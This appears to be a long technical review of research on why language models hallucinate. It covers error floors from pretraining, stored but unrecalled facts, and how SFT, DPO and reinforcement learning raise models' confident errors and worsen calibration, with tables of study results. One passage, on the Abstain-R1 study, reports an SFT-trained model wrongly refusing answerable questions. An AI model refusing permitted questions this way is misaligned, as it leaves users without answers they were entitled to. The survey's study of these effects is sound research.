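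The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was overall, such as how many people were born in each city. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible from these frequencies alone. Finally, they began to link particular people to particular attributes.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. The best possible prediction for an unseen person is the overall frequency of each attribute. But as soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they started assigning specific, wrong attributes to unseen people with too much confidence. They were still less confident about unseen people than about those they had trained on, which gave some signal of unfamiliarity, but their confidence was too high to be calibrated.

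The model made confident errors before any SFT, so SFT is not necessary for them. It is less clear how far this result carries over to large models. In the main set-up, a fixed population of people kept reappearing in new biographies, so the training data had almost no singletons and the model was never penalized for being confident about a new name. The singleton theorem would predict almost no errors on text like the training text, and it doesn't cover a sudden switch to people who were not in that text. Real pretraining text introduces new names all the time, which should make a model more cautious about them. The experiment therefore does not show how common confident errors are in a commercial base model.

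### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The errors discussed so far concern facts that the model never saw. A model can also make errors about facts that were in its training text, especially obscure ones. Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al., among others, documented this in 2023, and researchers usually took this to mean that models lack the capacity to store rare facts.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same effect of popularity in recent models but explain it differently. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue the passage or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right. To see whether the model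 could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. A fact counted as recalled if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

By these tests, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they had to answer straight away. When they could write out intermediate text before answering ("thinking"), they failed to recall 11–12%.

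For Gemini 3 Pro, the popularity of the Wikipedia page made a small difference to storage and a large one to recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro, without thinking | Most-viewed 20% of pages | Least-viewed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts that it recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| All facts that it stored and recalled | 84% | 60% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Storage accounts for three or four points of the 24-point gap, depending on which factor we change first, and recall accounts for the rest.

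Missing storage matters much more in smaller models. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Researchers often run fine-tuning experiments on small models, and results from a model that has not stored many facts may not apply to one whose problem is mostly recall.

The storage test is lenient, because a passage of about a hundred words may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that no one could guess from the context. Thinking helped models recall many more stored facts than unstored ones, which suggests that the test does distinguish the two. The recall test is strict. A model that misses any one of the four questions fails on that fact, so 26–34% is not the share of wrong answers. Partly right replies and abstentions counted as neither right nor wrong, but they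 made up less than 5% of the total.

These results are consistent with the singleton theorem, which sets a minimum error rate due to facts missing from the training text. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text and covers fairly prominent facts. Failures to recall facts that are in the text add errors beyond that minimum.

These results are also weaker evidence about pretraining than they may seem, because the tested models had been through post-training. Calderon and colleagues mention that new facts in post-training may interfere with the use of older ones. Some of the facts that the models store but can't recall may therefore have become inaccessible during SFT, and testing only finished models can't show how many.

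### The rate before any SFT

The evidence gives an error rate for some kinds of question, but no single base rate. If a base model tries to give the birthday of a person it has never read about, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If the model is calibrated and people ask for birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, its error rate across all such questions should be at least about the singleton rate. Theory gives no minimum error rate for facts that are in the text. A base model answering immediately could plausibly fail on a quarter or more of Wikipedia facts, but that is an extrapolation from finished models under a strict test.

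In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 birthday questions are about unseen people. If the model also fails to recall a quarter of the other 800 birthdays, and guesses whenever it doesn't know the birthday, it gives about 400 wrong answers in all, only half of which the singleton theorem accounts for.

A rate this high limits how many errors SFT can add. When a base model answers questions about unseen facts of this kind, it is almost always wrong already, so SFT can add errors on these facts only by making the model answer when it otherwise would not have.

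## What changes between a base model and its instruction-tuned version?

Developers often release a base model together with the instruction-tuned model they made from it, so researchers can put the same questions to both. Most such comparisons find that the tuned model is much more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Results differ on whether it also gives more wrong answers, and the comparisons can't show how much of either change is due to supervised fine-tuning.

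### Five pairs of models

A September 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues reports the largest increase in confident errors. They tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families. The 22,267 short factual questions came from two public sets: PopQA, generated from the Wikidata database, and TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts. Each model always output its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

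The table shows their main results, with the base model before each arrow and the tuned model after it. As before, confident errors are wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of answers at that confidence level that were wrong.

| | Wrong, of all questions | Confident errors | Wrong, of high-confidence answers |
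|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.7% → 58.4% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% → 62.1% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 54.4% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 42.3% → 52.4% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.0% → 56.6% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, while total errors rose by only 15% to 24%. In Qwen3-8B, the number of less confident errors hardly changed (11,986 before tuning and 11,993 after), so confident errors accounted for almost all of the net increase.

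The multiples are so large partly because the base models made so few confident errors. The last column matters more to someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to trust. The base models were right on at least 96% of their high-confidence answers, and the tuned models on 74% to 89%. But tuning raised confidence in correct answers as well as in errors. The tuned models gave two to four times as many high-confidence answers, and many of the additional ones were correct. In Mistral-7B, for example, confident correct answers rose from 2,378 to 4,133.

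In PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, but some concerned famous facts. The tuned Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan (it is Regina) with an average token probability of 0.987. The tuned Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with an average token probability of 0.992.

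### What counted as a wrong answer

Huang and colleagues scored each answer with a program that took the answer's first line, removed filler such as "Sure, the answer is", and looked for any recorded name of the correct answer. If the program found none, it marked the answer wrong, even if the model had said "I don't know". A tuned model that abstained more often than its base version would therefore have looked less accurate.

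This probably didn't inflate the number of confident errors. Two annotators read 500 of them and judged 493 plainly false. The other seven were borderline cases, such as "Khalil Gibran" instead of "Kahlil Gibran". But the annotators didn't check the less confident wrong answers, which make up most of the errors and could include abstentions.

Answer length also affects the results. Once a model has written the first token of a name, it usually gives the remaining tokens probabilities near 1. If the first token of a five-token name has a probability of 0.80, the average is then about 0.96, and the name counts as a high-confidence answer. If the model puts the same name in a sentence that it could have worded in several ways, the average can drop below 0.95, even though the model is no less confident in the fact. Huang and colleagues told the tuned models to reply with only the name, which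 should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

More seriously, their results contradict each other. The preprint also breaks down the results by question set for four of the five pairs. Across the two sets combined, the number of wrong answers falls by 17% to 19% after tuning. Mistral-7B's accuracy rises from 36% to 48% in the breakdown, but falls from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main results. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924 in the breakdown, but from 50 to 1,768 in the main results. Huang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

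Confident errors increase at least tenfold in both sets of numbers, so that finding doesn't depend on which set is right. But we can't tell from the study whether tuning increases or reduces the total number of errors.

### How much of the increase comes from the chat format?

People normally use a tuned model through a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. These markers, rather than the training, might make the model more confident. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models the question with only "Q:" before it and "A:" after it.

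| Confident errors | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The last column, calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts, doesn't support their conclusion that the changed parameters account for most of the increase in confident errors. Without the template, Mistral keeps about half of that increase, and the other two models keep much less.

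The claim holds up better when the effects are measured as ratios. With the bare question, the tuned LLaMA model makes 6.0 times as many confident errors as the base model, and the chat template multiplies that number by 5.9. The two factors are 13.7 and 1.9 for Mistral, and 4.1 and 2.4 for Qwen. By this measure, the parameters matter more than the template in two pairs and about equally in the third. The template accounts for so many of the additional errors because it multiplies a number that training has already raised. Neither way of dividing the increase is the correct one, because the two effects multiply each other. Shares of blame for an error can add up to more than 100% for the same reason.

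The test also changes more than the template. The base model's prompt included a request for only the name and two solved examples, the author of *1984* and the capital of France. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical, but according to their appendix, it had neither. Without the request, tuned models may have answered in sentences more often, which could have lowered the average token probability. Some of the drop from 1,630 to 864 may therefore be due to the missing request, in which case the test overstates the effect of the template.

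### The same prompt for both models

A cleaner test gives the base model and the tuned model the same prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives to that option's letter. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, so the models can't abstain.

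These are the averages over the six pairs:

| | Wrong, of all questions | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, same prompt | 28.2% | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 27.1% | 0.220 |

The tuned models made fewer errors but were much worse calibrated. When both models got the same prompt, 83% of the increase in calibration error remained, so training accounts for that share and the template for the rest. This is better evidence than Huang and colleagues provide that training itself changes confidence.

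The template's effect varies between model families. In the two Llama models, the template accounts for about half of the increase. In Huang and colleagues' test, removing the template also made more difference in the LLaMA family than in any other. The template's effect may therefore depend on how the developers trained the model, although the two studies used different versions of Llama and different measures.

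Choosing between four letters is easier than producing a name from memory, and a model that is overconfident in one task may not be equally overconfident in the other. Still, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found much the same pattern in three pairs of base and tuned models on several question-answering benchmarks. Tuning consistently raised the models' confidence and worsened their calibration, but changed their accuracy little.

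The calibration graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, mentioned earlier, already pointed the same way. Developers no longer seem to publish such graphs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders can't compare a model with its base version when the base version is private, so the evidence comes mostly from small and medium-sized open models and may not apply to the most capable ones.

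### Confidence in words

Because most users never see token probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how likely each option was to be correct. They used three methods: the probability of the word "true" when asked whether the answer was right, a stated percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions by every method, with and without the chat template.

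However, the base models were also poorly calibrated when they had to express their confidence. When they stated it as a percentage, their expected calibration error ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. The low calibration error of base models is therefore mostly a property of their token probabilities. It would help a developer who filters answers by probability, but not a user who asks the model whether it is sure.

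In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the tuned models how confident they were in a proposed answer to a question. They put the answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it. On average, the models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by stated percentages and 27 when measured by confidence phrases. It varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B.

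The answers and the model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the additional confidence came only from where the answer stood in the conversation. It didn't require the model to have chosen the answer, because the researchers tested all four options for every question. The tuned model's confidence therefore depends on whether an answer is presented as its own or as the user's, so we can't treat it as a single quantity to compare with the base model's.

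### Confidence about known facts

Simhi and colleagues found that tuned models are more confident than base models in their errors even about facts they know, not only about the unknown facts that SFT supposedly teaches them to guess. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts after seeing three solved examples. They then asked for the same facts in other ways, for instance after an instruction to be accurate or a hesitant request for help. The three base models they tested, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the type of prompt.

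In about 20% of the errors made by the base version of Mistral-7B, the first token had a probability of at least 0.5, while in about 20% of the tuned version's errors, it had a probability of at least 0.9. Missing knowledge can't explain this difference, because both versions had demonstrated knowledge of the facts.

However, a general rise in confidence can push more errors above a fixed threshold such as 0.95, even if right and wrong answers remain equally easy to tell apart. Simhi and colleagues therefore also set a separate threshold for each model, at the point that best divided its right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the share of Mistral-7B's errors about known facts that had confidence above this threshold, again with the base version before the arrow.

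| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| By first-token probability | 18% → 22% | 40% → 29% |
| By agreement among repeated answers | 11% → 23% | 20% → 31% |

Three of the four shares rose, but one fell considerably, so tuning did not always make the model's errors harder to separate from its correct answers. By this standard, the change is nowhere near the 10- to 35-fold increase that Huang and colleagues found with their fixed threshold.

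Developers could respond by setting a higher confidence threshold for tuned models' answers, but that might not help much. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of the tuned Mistral's high-confidence answers, accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

### What the comparisons leave open

These comparisons hardly test the imitation account, because they give the base model little or no chance to abstain. Huang and colleagues prompted base models with two solved examples, both of which had specific answers, and MMLU doesn't allow abstention. So a small change in total errors isn't evidence against the account. The increase in confident errors, which the account doesn't predict, suggests that post-training also has another effect.

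Without examples in the prompt, the base model would sometimes have written something other than an answer, and researchers would have had to decide how to score that output. Counting it as wrong would have made the base model look worse than it is, and excluding it would have meant scoring the two models on different sets of questions.

Tuning also changes what an answer means. A base model that completes "Q: Who directed *Star Wars*? A:" is predicting how a document would continue, and the document could be a quiz with a joke answer, whereas a tuned model that replies to a user is making a claim. A study that checks both answers against the same reference treats them as equivalent. If a hallucination is a false statement presented as true, one could argue that many of the base model's errors aren't hallucinations until someone uses the model as an assistant. On that view, tuning would turn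 those errors into hallucinations even if the answers stayed the same. This would matter to users, but it wouldn't be evidence about what the model had learned.

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the answer's wording. Suppose a base model gives "Orwell" a probability of 0.55 and "George Orwell" 0.40 as the author of *1984*, for a total of 0.95. Training it to always use full names could raise the probability of "George Orwell" to 0.95 without changing that total. Training could raise the probability of a wrong name in the same way. This could explain some of the increase in confident errors, but not all of the overconfidence, because tuned models are also overconfident on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

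Most of the tuned models in these studies are finished products, so the comparisons can't separate the effects of SFT from those of later training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) is a partial exception. It compares Pythia base models with the Dolly models, which are Pythia models fine-tuned on instruction data. The Pythia models were inaccurate but well calibrated, while the Dolly models were overconfident. This suggests that instruction tuning alone can cause overconfidence, but the questions tested understanding of causal language, not recall of facts.

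One of the most overconfident models in the same study was Qwen-7B-base, with confidence over 95% and accuracy of 32.8%. The study groups it with the instruction-tuned models despite its name. One possible explanation is that its pretraining already included instruction data, as Olmo 3's did. If so, comparing it with its tuned version would understate the effect of such data. To measure how much SFT contributes, researchers need a base model with public training data and checkpoints saved after each later training stage.

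## Is it supervised fine-tuning or the later training that matters?

A few developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see which stage a change appears in. SFT already makes models more confident, but the later stages add most of the confident errors, and DPO harms calibration more than SFT does. The later stages can also reduce the number of false claims, largely because the model abstains more.

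### Confident errors after each stage

Tülu 3 is an openly documented version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its developers trained it with SFT on about 940,000 examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. Huang and colleagues tested the model on their 22,267 short factual questions after each stage. The "wrong" row is calculated from their figures.

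| | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Confident errors, of all questions | 0.28% | 1.16% | 2.79% | 3.83% |
| Confident correct answers, of all questions | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| Wrong, of high-confidence answers | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| First-token entropy | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. An entropy of $H$ is equivalent to choosing evenly among $e^H$ tokens. That number is about 38 for the base model, 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after reinforcement learning.

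Training added 789 confident errors to the base model's 63. SFT added 195 of them (25%), DPO 46% and reinforcement learning 29%. But SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, more than DPO (2.4) or reinforcement learning (1.4). Nobody has tested whether the later stages would multiply errors by the same factors without SFT. If they did, the final number would be about 208 instead of 852. That is fewer than the 258 errors after SFT alone, so leaving out SFT would prevent more confident errors than leaving out DPO and reinforcement learning.

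The factor of 4.1 is uncertain. Huang and colleagues' main results give 38 confident errors for the same base model, not 63. If the base and tuned models got different prompts here, as they did for the main results, part of the increase at SFT comes from the prompt.

These counts don't show that any stage broke calibration either. The answers averaged about three tokens, and if each of three tokens has probability 0.95, their joint probability is about 0.86. So a calibrated model could get up to about 14% of such high-confidence answers wrong.

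In a second sequence, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is mostly due to answer length, because the SFT model answered in sentences of 10 to 13 tokens instead of three-token names. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, they counted 1,341 confident errors before SFT and 1,473 after.

### Why SFT can keep calibration and DPO need not

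Grouping answers by meaning avoids the problem of length. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They compared the base Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and another trained with both SFT and DPO. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

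Their explanation, like Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining, is that correcting miscalibration lowers the loss. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the probability on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving ten points of probability to the other answers would lower its expected log loss by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

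Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial proofs, that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Pretraining and SFT both minimise log loss, a proper scoring rule, so both should produce calibrated models, at least on questions like those in the training data.

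DPO minimises a different loss. For a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$, it is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. If raters always prefer $a$, DPO therefore never reaches a point at which $a$ is probable enough.

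If raters disagree, there is a best value of $\Delta$, but it still doesn't give calibrated answers. If 70% of them prefer $a$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, or $\Delta = \ln(7/3)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by about 4,800, so a model that started with even odds between the two would end up choosing $a$ 99.98% of the time. In effect, DPO applies a proper scoring rule to predictions of which answer raters will prefer, not to predictions of how likely an answer is to be true.

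Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also favours overconfidence. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance, a model that gives the first answer with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$. This is highest when the model always gives the first answer ($p = 1$).

The theory doesn't show that SFT is harmless, because real questions can differ from the SFT data. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other. They measured the distance between those probabilities and how often the models chose each option, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the maximum). For OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after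 SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, so SFT and DPO increased it by about the same amount.

Jang and colleagues also added the SFT changes to the base model's parameters in different proportions while keeping the prompt fixed. The distance grew as they added more of the change, so the prompt format can't explain the effect. These tests involve no factual knowledge and don't count hallucinations, but they show that SFT can concentrate a model's answers even without later training.

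### Testing DPO separately

Successive checkpoints differ in their training data as well as their training objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls such comparisons observational for this reason. Each stage also starts from the previous stage's model, so DPO may affect a model that has been through SFT differently than it would a base model. Few model families come with all their checkpoints, so researchers can't easily check whether a pattern holds across families.

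Huang and colleagues tested DPO more directly. They started with a tuned Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors and trained it on 3,000 preference pairs. It made 1,630 confident errors after one pass over the data and 2,409 after eight. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8% after the eighth.

They then repeated the training with a limit on how much the model could gain from widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. After eight passes, this version made 1,559 confident errors and still had an accuracy of 47.6%. Since the data and the starting model were the same, the lack of a limit in standard DPO caused the difference. Calibration still worsened with the limit, with expected calibration error rising from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

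This is good evidence that prolonged DPO can create confident errors, but it is weaker evidence about DPO as developers normally use it. A single pass had little effect on a model that was already overconfident. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two most probable tokens didn't keep growing under DPO.

### How can false claims fall while confidence rises?

Later training looks more favourable in the results for OLMo 3 7B. Becker and colleagues asked its public SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. Other models split the answers into claims and checked them against those pages. Some claims that the pages don't support may still be true. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

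| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, of 500 | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Supported, of all claims checked | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| Supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Unsupported claims | about 10,470 | about 6,210 | about 4,520 |
| Supported claims per biography written | 9.4 | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| Unsupported claims per biography written | 21.3 | 20.7 | 16.7 |

After DPO, the model made about 4,260 fewer unsupported claims, but it also declined to write 191 more biographies. The SFT model averaged 21.3 unsupported claims per biography, so declining 191 at random would have removed about 4,070 claims. The biographies the model still wrote after DPO contained almost as many unsupported claims as before.

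But abstention alone can't explain the effect of DPO, because the total number of supported claims rose even though the model wrote far fewer biographies. Reinforcement learning then reduced the number of unsupported claims per biography. We would expect the 29 additional refusals to produce only about a third of the fall in unsupported claims at that stage.

The gains didn't carry over to WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Refusals rose only from 7 to 25 after DPO and to 29 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims barely changed, going from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. The number of unsupported claims rose by about 17% after DPO, then fell back to about its earlier level after reinforcement learning. Later training therefore improved accuracy most where it also taught the model to abstain.

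A model can abstain more and still make more confident errors. Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning it gives 400 wrong answers, 20 of them with high confidence. If later training makes it decline 200 of those questions and it still answers the other 200 wrongly, 100 of them with high confidence, its errors fall from 400 to 200 while its confident errors rise from 20 to 100.

Even without abstention, overconfidence can reduce errors when answers are sampled at random. In the example with two possible answers, a calibrated model gives the better one 60% of the time and is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Reinforcement learning could make it always give the better answer and so be right 60% of the time. Errors would fall from 48 to 40 per 100 answers, but the model would give all 40 wrong answers with complete confidence. If the model always chose its most probable answer, as in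 Huang and colleagues' tests, it would make 40 errors both before and after reinforcement learning.

The results from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are therefore compatible. But they come from different model families and different kinds of questions, so they don't show that both changes happened in the same model.

### Does training for reasoning reduce abstention?

In OLMo 3, refusals rose slightly with reinforcement learning. But *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that have no answer, suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining, even in mathematics and other domains on which they were explicitly trained. In one test, researchers let the reasoning model s1.1 write up to 512 tokens before answering, then gradually raised the limit to 4,096. Its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of unanswerable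 maths problems and got worse on another.

These results don't directly contradict those from OLMo 3, because recognising that a maths problem lacks necessary information is a different skill from recognising that one can't remember someone's birthday.

The effect also depends on what the reward favours. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing. The trained model declined more of these questions than a 32-billion-parameter model that had only seen examples in its prompt. A version trained with SFT alone declined even more of them, but it also did worse on answerable questions and wrongly refused more of them than the other trained versions. So either kind of training can teach a model to abstain, but it is difficult to get the model to abstain on the right questions.

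Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new falsehoods. A reasoning model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then give the right answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes the whole text more probable, including the false statement. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this in six Qwen and Olmo models.

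Researchers collected false statements from reasoning that had led to rewarded answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tracked how often the model chose the false statement over three other plausible options. After training on the reasoning that contained a false statement, the model chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points, so a general rise in confidence is unlikely to explain the larger increase.

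On trivia questions, the increase was nearly as large when the model had corrected the false statement in its reasoning as when it hadn't. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that rewarding a hallucination made the model 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain from it later.

After training on a false statement, the model became much more likely to write it in response to the original question, not only to choose it from a list. Some errors in a finished reasoning model may therefore come from its own earlier guesses rather than from unfamiliar facts in the SFT data.

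## What happens when only the fine-tuning data change?

Researchers can isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data better by starting several SFT runs from the same base model and changing only the examples than by comparing successive checkpoints, which can't separate that effect from others. Such experiments show that the data substantially affect hallucination. Training on facts the base model doesn't know does most of its harm when it lasts long enough for the model to memorise them, and examples that teach the model to abstain produce the largest reductions in false answers.

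### Training on facts the model can't recall

Most later work builds on the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They took questions about Wikidata facts and used PaLM 2-S's 170 answers to each one to sort the facts into four categories:

| Category | What the base model did | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer was right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer was right with some prompts | 23% |
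| WeaklyKnown | Only randomly sampled answers were ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was right | 36% |

A program compared the answers with the reference word for word, so it could mark a correct paraphrase wrong. Of 100 answers it marked wrong, 90 really were wrong.

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of question types but different shares of unknown facts, from none to all. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes and tested it on 10,481 questions about other subjects. The models didn't abstain, so the error rates here are wrong answers as a share of all questions.

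The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, deleting the unknown facts from the training set hardly changed its accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything, and the runs with unknown facts did clearly worse than the same runs without them.

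Other runs used facts from a single category. The table is calculated from the accuracies that Gekhman and colleagues report.

| Facts in the training set | Wrong at the best point | Wrong after 50 passes | Wrong on HighlyKnown facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 59.5% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| MaybeKnown only | 56.4% | 56.8% | 2.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 60.8% | 64.6% | 26.5% |
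| Unknown only | 62.5% | 74.2% | 44.2% |
| Natural mix | 56.5% | 58.2% | 4.5% |

After 50 passes of training only on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, although the base model's most probable answer to them had always been right. The natural mix, in which roughly a third of the facts are unknown, is closer to what a developer would use. With that mix, accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower than with the best training set at the best point in training, and 1.4 points lower after 50 passes.

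A model trained on HighlyKnown facts did worse than one trained on MaybeKnown facts, mainly because it answered fewer MaybeKnown test questions correctly (60% against 70% at the best point in training). SFT apparently also teaches a model to use knowledge that it can't yet recall reliably.

### The linear relation

Gekhman and colleagues summarised their runs with a regression. Let $k$ be the number of known training examples that the model has learned so far, and $u$ the number of unknown ones, each divided by the size of the training set. Then, in percent,

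$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

For a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones ($k = 0.5$, $u = 0$). If the model learns the unknown facts as well, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this mix were 43.0% at the best point and 38.8% after 50 passes, so the formula is about two points too low but predicts the size of the fall well. Overall, it explains 86% of the variation in accuracy.

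This kind of regression can't by itself separate the effect of learning unknown facts from the effect of training for longer, because $u$ grows with each pass. The runs trained only on known facts show that longer training alone had little effect, since their accuracy barely fell between its best point and the fiftieth pass.

The effect also spread to kinds of question not in the training data. On seven such kinds, the coefficients were 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. Learning where obscure places are located therefore made the model slightly worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

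Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that aren't grounded in its knowledge. However, their models answered every question from the start, so they couldn't have begun to guess more often. The models also got at most 3.2% of test questions about unknown facts right in any of the single-category and natural-mix runs. The differences between runs therefore come almost entirely from known facts that the model no longer gave correctly. We would see the same pattern if training had damaged the model's memory.

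The experiment also doesn't show that SFT made the model worse than its base version, because the researchers don't report the base model's accuracy on the test. The categories give a rough range for it. HighlyKnown facts make up 23.5% of the test questions, and the base model's most probable answer to these was always right. MaybeKnown facts make up 25.8%, and on each of these it was right with between one and nine of the ten prompts. Its average accuracy with solved examples was therefore between 26% and 47%. The only run in the table below this range is the one in which the model memorised only unknown facts, which had an accuracy of 25.8%.

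### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested the imitation account more directly, by examining a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the base model did on it.

In the multiple-choice experiment described earlier, two models were trained on data that differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions. These were spread evenly over A to D for the first model and were only B or C for the second. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, both moved towards the "blind guess" that the imitation account predicts, with equal probabilities for all four letters in the first model and an even split between B and C in the second.

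They then trained three models on TriviaQA questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of twelve sampled answers wrong.

- With the true answer attached to every training question, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" attached to the unfamiliar training questions, the model increasingly abstained instead.
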